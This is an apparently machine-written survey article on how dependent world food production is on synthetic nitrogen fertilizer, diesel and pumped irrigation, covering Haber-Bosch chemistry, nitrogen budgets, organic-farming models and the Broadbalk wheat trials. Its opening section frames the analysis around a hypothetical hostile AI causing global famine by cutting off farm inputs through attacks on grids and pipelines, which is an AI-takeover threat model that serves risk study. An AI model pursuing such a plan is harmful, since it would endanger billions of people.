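# Dependence of world food production on synthetic nitrogen, diesel and pumped irrigation

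## What a modern harvest depends on

Modern farming depends on factory-made fertilizer, diesel for tractors and trucks, water pumped from wells and rivers, pesticides, and seed that farmers buy each year. One argument about catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) is that a hostile AI could cause a worldwide famine by cutting off these inputs. How far yields would fall, and after how many harvests, affects whether killing a large part of humanity would require new technology, such as an engineered pathogen, or only existing means, such as attacks on power grids and gas pipelines. It also affects how much time people would have to restart production before food ran short.

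What such a stop would do to crops is a separate question from whether an AI could cause and sustain it. Crops depend most on nitrogen fertilizer. *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (Our World in Data, 2017) estimates that it feeds about half of humanity.

### Why crops need nitrogen

Plants use nitrogen to build proteins, DNA and chlorophyll, the green pigment that captures light. A cereal crop that runs short of nitrogen has pale leaves and sets less grain. Nitrogen makes up 78% of the air, but its atoms there are joined in pairs by a strong triple bond that most plants cannot break. They can take up only reactive nitrogen, in forms such as ammonium or nitrate.

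Chemists call the conversion of nitrogen gas into reactive nitrogen "fixation". The International Energy Agency's *Ammonia Technology Roadmap* (2021) estimates how much five routes contribute each year. Bacteria in wild ecosystems fix nearly half of the total, 14% on land and 34% in the ocean. Farmed legumes such as soybeans and clover, which carry nitrogen-fixing bacteria in nodules on their roots, add about 15%. Lightning contributes 1%, and engines and furnaces contribute 7% as a by-product of burning fuel. Fertilizer factories account for the remaining 29%. Factories therefore fix about twice as much nitrogen as farmed legumes, a more useful comparison for agriculture because little of the ocean's share reaches fields.

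Reactive nitrogen circulates once it is in the soil. Crops take it up, the harvest removes part of it from the field, and roots, straw and manure return another part. Microbes break down this organic matter and release ammonium, which bacteria turn into nitrate. Some nitrogen is lost at each stage. Rain washes nitrate below the reach of roots, ammonia escapes from the surface as a gas, and microbes in waterlogged soil turn nitrate back into nitrogen gas. The nitrogen a crop obtains in a season without fertilizer is called the soil nitrogen supply. It comes from soil organic matter, residues, deposition from the air and natural fixation, and it allows an unfertilized field to bear a crop.

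Manure replaces some of the nitrogen that the harvest removes. Farmers spread about a quarter as much nitrogen in manure as in mineral fertilizer, according to the IEA. But animals excrete only nitrogen that was in their feed, and Our World in Data notes that today's large herds exist because synthetic nitrogen raised the crops that feed them. If the fertilizer stopped, the manure supply would shrink too, after a delay.

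Farmers apply an average of 87 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare of harvested cropland, according to estimates in the *Medium-Term Fertilizer Outlook 2025* (2025) from the International Fertilizer Association (IFA), the industry's trade body. National averages for rice range from 14 to 266 kilograms per hectare, according to IEA, so farmers in some countries would lose little synthetic nitrogen in a shortage. Wheat in temperate climates takes up 50–60% of the nitrogen applied, and lowland rice on coarse soils only about 30%. Each further kilogram adds less grain as a crop nears the highest yield that its site allows. On a heavily fertilized field, a modest cut in nitrogen therefore reduces the harvest by a smaller percentage than the cut itself, but the loss per kilogram grows as the cut deepens.

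### From natural gas and coal to urea

Synthetic nitrogen is fertilizer nitrogen made from air and hydrogen by the Haber-Bosch process. The German chemist Fritz Haber worked out the reaction in the laboratory, and Carl Bosch developed it for industry, where it came into large-scale use in 1913. The reaction itself is short:

N₂ + 3 H₂ → 2 NH₃

The nitrogen in synthetic fertilizer comes from the air and costs little. Most of an ammonia plant's equipment and energy goes into producing hydrogen, which nearly all of these plants make from fossil fuel and steam.

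In a plant that runs on natural gas, the operators first remove sulphur, which would ruin the catalysts further on. They then react the gas, which is mostly methane, with steam at high temperature:

CH₄ + H₂O → CO + 3 H₂

A second reactor brings the carbon monoxide together with more steam and yields further hydrogen:

CO + H₂O → CO₂ + H₂

A chemical solution absorbs the carbon dioxide, and a final cleaning step removes the last traces of carbon oxides. Compressors then push the remaining hydrogen and nitrogen over a catalyst, usually iron, at 400–650 °C and 100–400 times atmospheric pressure. Only part of the mixture reacts on each pass. The plant condenses the ammonia out and recycles the rest until more than 98% of the hydrogen has reacted.

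Coal plants get their hydrogen by heating coal with steam and oxygen, which produces a mixture of carbon monoxide and hydrogen. The Haber-Bosch step then runs as it does in a gas plant. Natural gas was used to make 72% of the world's ammonia in 2020, and coal 26%. The IEA estimates that coal accounts for around 85% of ammonia output in China, the largest producer.

Ammonia plants use natural gas as a raw material as well as a fuel. In the usual type of plant, more than 60% of the gas is feedstock and the rest provides heat. Electricity is about 1% of the energy that an efficient gas-based plant uses, but the plant needs it to synthesise ammonia and remove carbon dioxide. Losing either gas or electricity can therefore stop production, and restoring the grid would not restart a plant whose gas pipeline was still empty.

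Ammonia is a gas at ordinary temperatures, awkward and dangerous to handle, and farmers apply only a few percent of it directly. More than half goes into urea, a white solid that manufacturers make by combining ammonia with carbon dioxide, much of it the same carbon dioxide that the ammonia plant has just removed:

2 NH₃ + CO₂ → CO(NH₂)₂ + H₂O

Urea is 46% nitrogen by weight and keeps in an ordinary dry warehouse. In moist soil, an enzyme breaks it down into ammonium within days. At the world's average rate of application, one tonne of urea supplies the nitrogen for about five hectares.

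Factories worldwide produced 190.5 million tonnes of ammonia and 201 million tonnes of urea in 2024, according to IFA. These figures overlap because much of the ammonia went into making the urea. Brioche (2026), in the US Geological Survey summary *Nitrogen (Fixed)—Ammonia*, counts only the nitrogen in the ammonia (82% of its weight) and estimates output at 160 million tonnes for 2025, including 49 million from China. The world used 118.3 million tonnes of nitrogen as fertilizer in the 2024/25 season, according to IFA's *Medium-Term Fertilizer Outlook 2026-2030* (2026). That is about three quarters of the nitrogen in a year's ammonia output, slightly above the 70% that IEA gives as fertilizer's share. Most of the rest goes into explosives, plastics and synthetic fibres.

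### The other inputs

Phosphate and potash supply phosphorus and potassium, the other two nutrients that crops need in quantity. Manufacturers make both from mined minerals, and farmers used 48.5 million tonnes of phosphate and 41.2 million tonnes of potash in 2024/25. Crops remove some of each every season, but many soils hold a reserve from earlier applications, so a farmer can often skip a year. IFA finds that farmers cut phosphate and potash before nitrogen when fertilizer becomes expensive, and that the risk to yields builds up over several seasons. After prices peaked in 2022, many farmers rebuilt the potash in their soils, having applied less for up to two years.

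Diesel powers the tractors that prepare and sow the land, the combines that harvest the crop, and most of the trucks that take the grain away. The machines last for years, but every pass over a field burns fuel that has to be replaced.

Pumped water is much the same. Wells, pumps and canals last from year to year, but the crop uses up the water within the season, and pumping more takes electricity or diesel.

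Pesticides include herbicides against weeds, insecticides, and fungicides against plant disease. Farmers buy and spray them again for each crop, often several times, because most stop working within weeks or months.

Farmers need seed every season, but they do not have to buy all of it. Wheat and rice growers can save part of their harvest to sow. Maize growers who plant hybrids, which are first-generation crosses between two inbred lines, buy new seed each year because seed saved from a hybrid produces an uneven, lower-yielding crop.

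Estimating the harm from losing each input separately and then adding the results counts some of the harm twice, because the scarcest requirement sets the yield. Agronomists call this the law of the minimum. IEA notes that nitrogen cannot make up for missing water or a missing nutrient. Maize that dries out in July for lack of pumped water gains little from a full application of urea, and irrigation does less for a crop that lacks nitrogen.

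### Yield, production and an input halt

Yield is the harvest per hectare, and production is yield multiplied by the area harvested. A nitrogen shortage lowers the yield of fields that farmers still sow and reap, while a diesel shortage can reduce the area harvested by leaving fields unsown or ripe crops unharvested. If yield fell by 30% and the harvested area by 10%, production would fall by 37%.

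An input halt is a sudden, worldwide stop in the supply of synthetic nitrogen, fuel, grid power and agrochemicals to farms. No such halt has ever happened. Past shortages hit single countries or raised prices without cutting off the world's supply, so all evidence about a full halt is indirect. Farmers could still use any stocks they already had on the day of the halt. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues model harvests after large-scale damage to the electrical grid, and they also assume that farmers have stocks of fuel, fertilizer and pesticides to ration in the first year.

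Ammonia producers in the United States held only about 440,000 tonnes of nitrogen at the end of 2025, by Brioche's estimate, or about eleven days of the country's consumption. The government keeps no stockpile. Dealers and farmers also hold finished fertilizer, and their stocks build up before each application season and run down during it.

### The crop calendar

Farmers usually give a cereal crop some of its nitrogen around sowing and the rest as top-dressing, which is fertilizer spread on the growing crop. The months below for sowing, fertilizing and harvesting are approximate and shift with latitude and weather.

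| Crop | Sowing | Main nitrogen applications | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter wheat, western Europe | September–November | February–May | July–August |
| Maize, US Midwest | April–May | April–June, on some farms the autumn before | September–November |
| Wheat, northern India | November–December | November–January | March–April |
| Monsoon rice, India | June–August | June–September | October–December |
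| Second-crop maize, Brazil | January–March | January–April | June–August |
| Wheat, southern Australia | April–June | April–August | October–January |

If a halt began on 1 March, Indian wheat would have received all its nitrogen and be a few weeks from harvest. The danger to it would be a lack of fuel for combines and power for the last irrigations. European winter wheat would still need most of its nitrogen, so the July harvest would be smaller unless the fertilizer was already on the farm. American maize, not yet sown, would need both fuel and nitrogen within weeks, and Australian wheat would need them soon after.

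If a halt came on 1 August instead, European farmers would be finishing their wheat harvest, and American maize would already have its nitrogen and need only fuel for harvesting. The first European wheat crop to miss its spring nitrogen would be harvested the following July, almost a year later. Indian rice would suffer sooner because it would have received only part of its top-dressing. The date alone can therefore shift a region's first nitrogen-starved harvest by many months. Losing diesel or grid power would disrupt farming immediately on any date, because farmers somewhere are sowing, irrigating or harvesting in every month.

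The 2026 disruption showed, on a smaller scale, that the timing of a supply interruption matters. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf and a major channel for urea exports, almost stopped on 28 February. Brazil, Europe and the United States had inventories by then, according to IFA, but at the end of April India, Mexico, Australia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa still had to buy fertilizer for their coming seasons.

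## The estimate that synthetic nitrogen feeds half of humanity

The estimate that synthetic nitrogen feeds about half of humanity comes from a few calculations, the best known of which are by Vaclav Smil, a geographer at the University of Manitoba. Smil (1999) wrote in *Detonator of the population explosion* that almost two-fifths of the world's people would not be here without ammonia synthesis. Smil (2002) showed the calculation behind his estimate of about 40% in *Nitrogen and food production*.

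In *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, Erisman, Sutton and colleagues (2008) estimated that synthetic nitrogen fed 44% of the world's population in 2000 and 48% in 2008. They described the 44% as consistent with Smil's result. They also cited Stewart and colleagues (2005), who reviewed long-term field trials and attributed 30–50% of the increase in crop yields to nitrogen fertilizer.

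Our World in Data relies on these three works when it states that estimates converge on 40–50%. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Erisman and colleagues drew on the other two, and Stewart and colleagues measured yields rather than numbers of people. The site's chart of population with and without fertilizer also uses shares from the graph in the 2008 article by Erisman and colleagues. According to the notes to Our World in Data's *World Population (without Haber-Bosch nitrogen)* (2017), its compilers extended those shares to 2015 by assuming about 50%, give or take two points, so the chart adds no evidence from after 2008. Slate (2013) used the same graph for its statement that a world without the Haber-Bosch process could sustain only 3.5 billion people.

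### The nitrogen budget

Smil reached his figure in two ways. One was a nitrogen budget, a tally of how much reactive nitrogen enters the world's cropland in a year and where it goes. In the mid-1990s cropland received about 170 million tonnes from fertilizer, natural fixation, recycled manure and residues, deposition, irrigation water and seed. Fertilizer accounted for 78 million tonnes, and Smil put its share of the nitrogen that crops received at 44–51%. Crops supplied about 85% of the nitrogen in food protein, either directly or as animal feed, and the rest came from pasture and fisheries. Fertilizer therefore supplied roughly half of that 85%, or about 40% of the nitrogen in food protein.

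The result is sensitive to both factors. The blog xefer (2004) summarises another version of Smil's calculation, in which fertilizer supplies 40% of crop nitrogen and crops supply 75% of dietary protein. Those values lower the result to a third.

The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Cropland nutrient balance* (2025) provides figures for a more recent budget. Over the last decade, farmers applied an average of 102 million tonnes of mineral fertilizer nitrogen a year. This was 56% of all nitrogen inputs, so total inputs were about 182 million tonnes a year.

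| Step | Smil, mid-1990s | FAO figures, last decade |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen entering cropland each year | 170 million tonnes | 182 million tonnes |
| Synthetic nitrogen | 78 million tonnes | 102 million tonnes |
| Synthetic share of inputs | 46% | 56% |
| Share of dietary nitrogen from cropland | 85% | 85% (Smil's value) |
| Synthetic share of dietary nitrogen | about 40% | about 48% |

The rise between the two columns is partly because Smil counted recycled crop residues and irrigation water as inputs and FAO does not, so fertilizer makes up a larger share of FAO's total.

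Both columns are also based on the assumption that a kilogram of nitrogen is equally likely to end up in the crop whatever its source. Ladha, Tirol-Padre and colleagues (2016), in *Global nitrogen budgets in cereals*, avoided that assumption for maize, rice and wheat, which receive about half of the world's nitrogen fertilizer. They multiplied the fertilizer nitrogen that farmers applied to the three crops from 1961 to 2010 by the fraction that crops recover in field studies: 56% for maize, 48% for wheat and 36% for rice. They estimated that 746 million tonnes of fertilizer nitrogen reached the crops, or 48% of the 1,551 million tonnes of nitrogen in the harvested grain and straw. A slow decline in soil nitrogen, which they estimated from 114 long-term experiments, supplied another 4%.

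Most of the remaining 48% came from manure, atmospheric deposition and bacteria that fix nitrogen in soil and water rather than in legume nodules. The contribution of those bacteria is difficult to measure. Ladha and colleagues calculated it by subtracting the other sources from the total, so their estimate includes any errors in the rest of the budget.

The fifty-year average understates how much cereals depend on fertilizer now, because farmers applied about ten times as much to them in 2010 as in 1961. In 2010 they applied 57.6 million tonnes of nitrogen, of which 30.6 million escaped to the environment. That leaves 27 million tonnes in the crops, or 56% of the nitrogen in that year's harvest.

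Two corrections to the recent world budget change the estimate in opposite directions. If crops recover only 47% of fertilizer nitrogen, the average for the three cereals, they take up 48 of FAO's 102 million tonnes. That is about 48% of the 99 million tonnes that harvests remove, and about 41% of dietary nitrogen. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the recovery figure includes straw and FAO's harvest figure does not. Counting the synthetic nitrogen in manure raises the share. By the IEA's ratio, farmers spread about 25 million tonnes of manure nitrogen a year. If half of it was originally synthetic, the synthetic share of inputs rises from 56% to about 63%, and the share of dietary nitrogen rises to about 54%. The estimates therefore range from roughly 40% to 55%, and "about half" is a fair round number.

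### The population counterfactual

Smil also estimated how many people farmers could feed at the yields of 1900, when the world used less than half a million tonnes of fertilizer nitrogen. That year, 850 million hectares of cropland supported 1,625 million people, or 1.9 per hectare. At that rate, the 1,500 million hectares of cropland at the end of the century could feed about 2,900 million. On an overwhelmingly vegetarian diet, food from grazing and fisheries would raise the total to 3,200 million, about half of the 6 billion people then alive. On the average diet of the 1990s, the total falls to 2,400 million, or 40% of the population.

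The 40% in the counterfactual is the share of people whom the old yields could still feed, which leaves 60% without food, or 47% if people ate the vegetarian diet. The figure from the nitrogen budget is also 40%, but it is the share of dietary protein that came from fertilizer.

Going back to the yields of 1900 also removes the gains from a century of plant breeding, irrigation, pest control and machinery, so the method overstates what fertilizer did by itself. But the contributions are hard to separate, because many modern varieties need plenty of nitrogen to reach their potential. Norman Borlaug, who bred the short-stemmed wheats of the Green Revolution, compared the new varieties to catalysts and fertilizer to fuel.

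Erisman and colleagues tried to allow for the other improvements. They estimated that a hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008, and assumed that without additional nitrogen, other advances would have raised productivity by 20% between 1950 and 2000. They do not show the calculation in their four-page article, but these inputs come close to reproducing their result. Raising 1.9 by 20% gives about 2.3 people per hectare, or 53% of 4.3, which leaves 47% of people dependent on fertilizer.

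The estimate depends on the assumption that other improvements could have raised productivity by 20% without more nitrogen, a figure the article does not derive. The share of humanity dependent on synthetic nitrogen would be 56% with no such improvements, and 34% if breeding, irrigation and other changes could have raised productivity by 50%.

### From dietary nitrogen to famine

Writers often merge three claims that need different evidence:

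- About half of the nitrogen in people's food comes from factories.
- Farmers could not feed about half of today's people in the long run without synthetic nitrogen.
- About half of humanity would starve soon after the supply stopped.

The origin of dietary nitrogen does not determine how many people farmers could feed without fertilizer. Slate treats the two as the same thing when it follows the figure of 3.5 billion people with the statement that half the nitrogen in a reader's body is synthetic. The two differ because many people eat more protein than they need. Smil calculated that the world's food supply in the mid-1990s contained almost 75 grams of protein per person per day. A 40% cut, shared equally, would leave 45 grams. The international standard at the time was 0.75 grams per kilogram of body weight, which is also 45 grams for an adult of 60 kilograms.

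The cut would fall unevenly, and some of the food would spoil. Rich countries had almost 100 grams of protein per person per day, while poor countries had less than 70, much of it lower-quality plant protein. Calories would fall as well. Even so, losing 40% of dietary nitrogen is different from losing the food for 40% of people.

Neither the budget nor the counterfactual includes evidence about timing, so neither can support the claim about sudden starvation. The counterfactual compares settled food systems with and without fertilizer and leaves out the years in between. Erisman and colleagues associate the Haber-Bosch process with about 4 billion births since 1908. If the process had never existed, many of those people would not have been born, so the population could have stayed smaller without a famine on that scale.

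If the supply of synthetic nitrogen stopped today, farmers would still have fields that had been fertilized for decades. According to Ladha and colleagues, 10–40% of the fertilizer nitrogen applied to a cereal crop typically enters soil organic matter during the season, and where soil nitrogen is stable, the soil releases about as much as it gains. This release would continue but decline after the fertilizer stopped. Crops that already had their nitrogen would still ripen, and people could draw on stored grain and eat some of the grain meant for livestock.

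Other effects could make a sudden stop worse than the long-run figure. A settled system without synthetic fertilizer would have legumes in its rotations, animals near its fields and a population matched to its harvests. A sudden halt would leave no time for these changes. Yields could fall below those of a mature organic system after the soil's nitrogen reserve had run down and before substitutes had built up. The number of deaths would also depend on who could still obtain food. The long-run estimate of one half is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on deaths from a halt.

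### Overuse, livestock feed and waste

Critics of the estimate point out that farmers apply far more nitrogen than crops use. According to FAO, only 55% of nitrogen inputs to the world's cropland ended up in the harvest in 2023, leaving a surplus of 85 million tonnes. Erisman and colleagues report that of about 100 million tonnes of Haber-Bosch nitrogen used in agriculture in 2005, people consumed only 17 million in crops, dairy and meat. *Biological nitrogen fixation and prospects for ecological intensification in cereal-based cropping systems* (2022) reports that nitrogen fertilizer use has grown almost ninefold since 1961, while cereal production has grown fourfold.

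These figures show that farmers could use less synthetic nitrogen, but not that they could use none. There is more room to cut in Asia, where the surplus averages 95 kilograms per hectare, than in Africa, where it averages 13. Without synthetic fertilizer, the world's cropland would receive about 80 million tonnes of nitrogen a year instead of 182 million. At today's efficiency, the harvest would then contain 44% as much nitrogen as it does now. If efficiency rose to 90%, above which FAO sees a risk of depleting the soil, it would contain about 73%. Even this is an overestimate, because the 80 million tonnes include manure and deposition that partly come from synthetic nitrogen.

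Livestock feed offers more room to save nitrogen. In Smil's budget, crops for food and feed contained 53 million tonnes of nitrogen. Animals ate 33 million tonnes of it and returned about 5 million in meat, milk and eggs. Smil estimated that US dairy cows turn about 40% of the protein in their feed into milk protein, while chickens turn 25% into meat, pigs 13% and beef cattle only 5%.

Smil concluded that the 40% figure overstates the dependence of affluent countries and understates that of low-income ones. Affluent countries used about 35% of the world's nitrogen fertilizer in the 1990s, and he judged that they could cut their use by half or even two-thirds and still eat adequately, which would reduce world use by 18–23%. Low-income countries used the other 65%, and he wrote that fertilizer made the difference between malnutrition and an adequate diet for at least a third of humanity.

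Rich countries export part of their surplus. In the late 1990s, US farm exports contained about a third of the nitrogen in the country's harvest. A cut in synthetic nitrogen that left Americans well fed could reduce what importing countries were able to buy, unless Americans ate less meat and exported the grain they saved.

Waste adds to the slack. Food supply in affluent countries averaged about 3,200 kilocalories per person per day, while surveys put actual intake in the United States as low as 2,000. Smil estimated that about 30% of the food available in rich countries went to waste. Some of that waste is unavoidable, and reducing the rest would feed hungry people elsewhere only if rich countries bought less food and the surplus was shipped to those who need it.

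### Models of fully organic farming

Organic rules ban synthetic nitrogen, so models of a wholly organic world give some idea of how far changes in diet, feed and waste could make up for its loss. They are an imperfect stand-in for a halt in inputs, because organic farmers also give up synthetic pesticides but keep their tractors, diesel and pumps, and in the models they have time to change their rotations and herds.

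*Strategies for feeding the world more sustainably with organic agriculture* (Muller, Schader and colleagues, 2017) modelled the food supply of more than 9 billion people in 2050. It assumed that organic yields would be 8–25% lower than conventional ones and that legumes would cover 20% of organic cropland. Under these assumptions, converting all farming to organic required 16–33% more cropland than conventional farming. No extra land might be needed if farmers stopped growing feed on arable land and food waste were halved, but the share of protein from animal products would then fall from 38% to 11%.

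Nitrogen remained the difficulty, because converting every farm to organic turned the global nitrogen balance from a surplus into a deficit. Nitrogen supply stayed tight even with less animal feed and less food waste. It was acceptable when 60% of farming was organic and both feed from arable land and food waste were halved. The model left out nitrogen from human excreta and atmospheric deposition, either of which would reduce the deficit.

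In this model, a nitrogen deficit does not lower the harvest. The yield gap comes from comparisons of existing organic and conventional farms. As long as organic farms are few, they can use manure from animals that ate conventionally fertilized feed, but a wholly organic world would have no such manure.

Barbieri, Pellerin and colleagues (2021), in *Global option space for organic agriculture is delimited by nitrogen availability*, modelled yields as depending on available nitrogen. They found that the gap between organic and conventional production widened as organic farming spread, and that a fully organic world would produce 36% less food for people. A conference summary of the model, *Nitrogen availability is likely to challenge organic farming production* (2020), reports a 57% drop in food energy from cropland, with nitrogen shortage responsible for 77% of the gap.

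Food for people fell by less than crop output because the researchers also redesigned livestock farming. They cut the world's herd by 20%, replaced many pigs and poultry with grazing animals, and moved animals to where cropland needed manure. Without these changes, the animals would have needed more feed than all the world's cropland produced. The effects varied by region, with drastic losses in North America and Europe and gains in parts of Central and South America and Central Asia.

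With today's diets, 36% less food would feed about 36% fewer people, a somewhat smaller share than Smil and Erisman estimated. Diet could explain part of the difference. INRAE's *Nitrogen* (2021), the French agricultural research institute's press release on the study, compares average consumption of 2,890 kilocalories a day with a sufficient 2,200. Cutting 2,890 by 36% leaves about 1,850, which is too little even if shared equally. In the study, 60% of the world's cropland could be organic and still meet demand with the lower intake, redesigned herds and waste cut by at least half.

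Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui (2023), in *Sevenfold variation in global feeding capacity*, obtained a much wider range, calculating that existing farmland could feed 3–14 billion people under organic fertilization. The number depended mainly on how much of the crop goes to animals and how much nitrogen escapes. At today's nitrogen efficiency, the maximum was 7.4 billion, which required feeding no crops to animals. Reaching nearly 14 billion required raising efficiency on cropland from 44% to 70%, using manure better, growing more legumes and recycling far more waste. These figures are upper bounds because the model matches food perfectly to need across the world.

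An entirely vegan diet would lower that 14 billion to 6.6 billion, because there would be no grazing animals to carry nitrogen from grassland to cropland in their manure. In a fertilizer shortage, feeding less grain to animals would therefore help, but slaughtering all the cattle that live on grass could reduce the food supply.

Morais (2021) is more optimistic, finding that organic farming is feasible worldwide and performs about as well as conventional farming if both are fully optimized. This result describes what a carefully planned food system could achieve, and is weak evidence about one that suddenly loses its fertilizer.

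### Legumes, manure and human excreta

Before synthetic nitrogen, farmers relied on recycled waste and legumes. According to Smil, early twentieth-century farmers in China supplied about 50 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare this way and supported about 5.5 people per hectare on an almost entirely vegetarian diet. Today's world has about five people per hectare of cropland, but feeding them this way would be harder, because the Chinese farmers relied on heavy manual labour and long-established recycling, and much of the world's cropland is colder or drier. Even where crops could grow all year, the most intensive use of these traditional methods supplied no more than 120–150 kilograms per hectare, while by 2002 Chinese farmers were applying nearly 200 kilograms of synthetic nitrogen per hectare.

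Of the three substitutes, only legumes add new nitrogen. Crops in the Americas already fix 22 million tonnes of nitrogen a year, more than half of the world total, mainly in soybean fields. Little of this helps the next crop because harvesting the beans removes so much nitrogen. According to Smil, high-yielding US soybeans can remove up to 80 kilograms per hectare more than they fix. People could eat the beans instead of feeding them to animals, but to fertilize cereals, farmers would need clover, alfalfa or other legumes to plough in or return to the field as manure.

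Döring and Neuhoff (2021), in *Upper limits to sustainable organic wheat yields*, modelled a farm in a high-yielding area with fodder legumes on a third of its land. Even with an optimistic 282 kilograms of nitrogen fixed per hectare of legumes, wheat yielded only 62% as much per hectare as with mineral fertilizer. Total wheat production would be about 41% of that from a farm growing fertilized wheat on all its land. At the same rate of fixation, replacing all 102 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen would take about 360 million hectares of legumes, nearly a quarter of the world's cropland, even if none of the nitrogen were lost before reaching the next crop.

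Legumes also need time, because the next cereal crop benefits only after the legume has grown for a season or more. A farm that puts a third of its land under legumes each year needs three years to cover every field. Land under legumes stops producing grain immediately, so the switch would reduce the first harvest. Suppliers hold only enough legume seed for today's plantings, so farmers would also have to multiply it to plant several times that area.

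Manure is available immediately, but most of it already goes onto fields. Ladha and colleagues estimate that cereals took up only 38% of the manure nitrogen that farmers applied between 1961 and 2010, compared with 47% of the fertilizer nitrogen. Larger herds would take years to breed and would need more feed. Manure may contribute little even in a favourable setting such as Bhutan, where cattle get about three quarters of their feed from forests and grassland, and synthetic fertilizer provides only 27% of the nitrogen supply. *Is Bhutan destined for 100% organic?* simulated a national conversion to organic farming with no increase in the herd, and found that manure could not fill the gap, leaving 22% less nitrogen available.

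Human excreta contained close to 23 million tonnes of nitrogen a year in the mid-1990s, according to Smil. Scaled up for population growth, the amount today would be a little over 30 million tonnes, about 30% of synthetic nitrogen use. If crops took up the same share of it as they do of manure nitrogen, they would gain about 12 million tonnes, compared with about 48 million from fertilizer. Farmers already use some of this nitrogen, and the total would shrink as people ate less protein.

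People excrete nitrogen every day, so the speed of returning it to farmland would depend on collection and transport. Most people in cities use sewers, which dilute the waste and carry it to rivers, coasts or treatment plants. Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui estimate that about 5% of the nitrogen in food waste and excreta returns to farmland today, and they set 30% as an ambitious upper value. Villages could begin collecting waste with pits, buckets and carts within weeks. Cities would have to keep it out of the sewers, make it safe to handle and haul it to distant fields, which would be harder if diesel had run out too.

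## Yields on plots that never receive fertilizer

Long-term field experiments measure what fertilizer contributes to real crops, whereas nitrogen budgets estimate it from worldwide totals. Researchers give each plot the same treatment every year, often for decades, and weigh every harvest. *The importance of long-term experiments in agriculture* (Johnston and Poulton, 2018) reports that John Bennet Lawes, who founded the oldest of these experiments, thought that only long runs gave reliable conclusions because yields vary so much with each year's weather.

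An unfertilized control is a plot that receives no fertilizer year after year. Its harvest shows how much the soil nitrogen supply can support once the land has adjusted. Some trials also have plots that receive every nutrient except nitrogen, and only these isolate nitrogen's effect. Agronomists usually report the difference between the fertilized and control yields as a share of the fertilized yield. If fertilized wheat yields 6 tonnes per hectare and the control yields 1 tonne, they attribute 83% of the fertilized yield to fertilizer.

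### Broadbalk

Lawes and the chemist Joseph Henry Gilbert sowed the first experimental wheat on Broadbalk, a field at Rothamsted in southern England, in autumn 1843. Wheat has grown on all or part of it every year since. *The Broadbalk Wheat Experiment, Rothamsted, UK*, by Poulton, Johnston and colleagues, describes its history. Profits from Lawes's fertilizer business paid for his trials. Lawes and Gilbert wanted to know how long ordinary wheat land could keep yielding, and which nutrient would run short first. Their results helped refute the German chemist Justus von Liebig's 1843 claim that crops could get enough nitrogen from the air.

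The treatments run in strips about 300 metres long. One strip has had no fertilizer or manure since at least 1852. Others receive phosphorus, potassium and magnesium, with or without a fixed amount of nitrogen. The highest nitrogen rate was originally 144 kilograms per hectare and has been 288 since 1985. Another strip receives 35 tonnes of farmyard manure per hectare. Lawes and Gilbert did not randomize or repeat the treatments, as a modern trial would, which limits the statistical analysis. Poulton and colleagues trust the results because the strips are large.

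Wheat grown without fertilizer on Broadbalk, a field at Rothamsted, has generally yielded about 1 tonne per hectare since records began, according to Perryman, Glendining and colleagues (2023) in *Broadbalk mean long-term yields of winter wheat 1852-2022*. Nearby farms harvested about 1.2 tonnes per hectare in the 1840s. Broadbalk wheat given 144 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare yielded a little under 3 tonnes until 1967, and that yield doubled in 1968, when Rothamsted switched to a short-strawed variety. The record is 13.8 tonnes, from a plot given 288 kilograms of nitrogen in 2014.

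The table shows the mean yields that Poulton and colleagues reported for the second wheat crop after a two-year break from wheat. All three treatments had adequate phosphorus, potassium and magnesium, so they differed only in nitrogen.

| Variety and harvest years | No nitrogen (t/ha) | 144 kg nitrogen (t/ha) | 288 kg nitrogen (t/ha) | Yield without nitrogen as a share of yield with 144 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
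| Brimstone, 1985–90 | 1.47 | 6.77 | 7.85 | 22% |
| Apollo, 1991–95 | 0.65 | 6.80 | 7.88 | 10% |
| Hereward, 1996–2000 | 1.01 | 6.23 | 8.43 | 16% |
| Hereward, 2001–04 | 1.06 | 4.73 | 7.02 | 22% |
| Hereward, 2005–12 | 1.45 | 5.79 | 8.03 | 25% |
| Crusoe, 2013–18 | 1.02 | 5.96 | 8.40 | 17% |

Wheat that received no nutrients yielded 0.90 tonnes in 2013–18, almost as much as wheat that lacked only nitrogen. Nitrogen is therefore the first nutrient to limit the unfertilized crop, although wheat given nitrogen without phosphate or potash yielded less than half as much as wheat given the full mixture.

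Even the unfertilized strip receives some nitrogen from the air. Deposition at Rothamsted rose from about 10 kilograms per hectare a year in the 1880s to about 45 in the 1980s. Modelling suggested that the crop took up roughly half of the 1980s amount. Deposition has since fallen to about 10 again, and Poulton and colleagues think this may explain why unfertilized yields have declined since the early 1980s. A halt in inputs would also reduce deposition.

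Crop rotation also raises yields. Without fertilizer, mean yields ranged from 0.2 to 1.8 tonnes under continuous wheat, and from 1.2 to 2.9 tonnes in the first wheat crop after a two-year break. The break mainly controls take-all, a root fungus that builds up when wheat is grown every year. Ploughing in the straw since 1986 has made little or no difference.

Manure can replace synthetic nitrogen on this field. In 2013–18, wheat grown with manure alone yielded 5.63 tonnes per hectare, close to the yield with 144 kilograms of fertilizer nitrogen. But the manure applied to each hectare every year contained about 249 kilograms of nitrogen, and Lawes recognized that no farmer would have that much manure for every field.

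### Why modern varieties widen the gap

In the late 1980s, Rothamsted grew an old wheat, Squarehead's Master, beside the modern Brimstone to test how much of the rise in yields came from breeding. The plots received 0 to 288 kilograms of nitrogen (Austin, Ford and colleagues, 1993, *Old and modern wheat cultivars compared on the Broadbalk wheat experiment*). Poulton and colleagues report that Brimstone's maximum grain yield was about 1.5 tonnes higher under continuous wheat and 3.5 tonnes higher after a two-year break. The two wheats produced the same total weight of grain and straw. Breeders had developed a plant that puts more of its growth into grain, and its short stem is less likely to fall over when farmers apply more nitrogen.

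A plant short of nitrogen has little growth to redirect into grain. Modern varieties have therefore raised fertilized yields by several tonnes a hectare, while unfertilized yields are still about what they were in the 1850s. Averages that include many decades of old varieties understate how much today's wheat would lose in the long run without fertilizer. It is also wrong to treat yields from before synthetic nitrogen as the natural floor, because the 1.2 tonnes a hectare that farmers harvested then came from land in rotation, some of it manured.

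### Trials in the United States and the tropics

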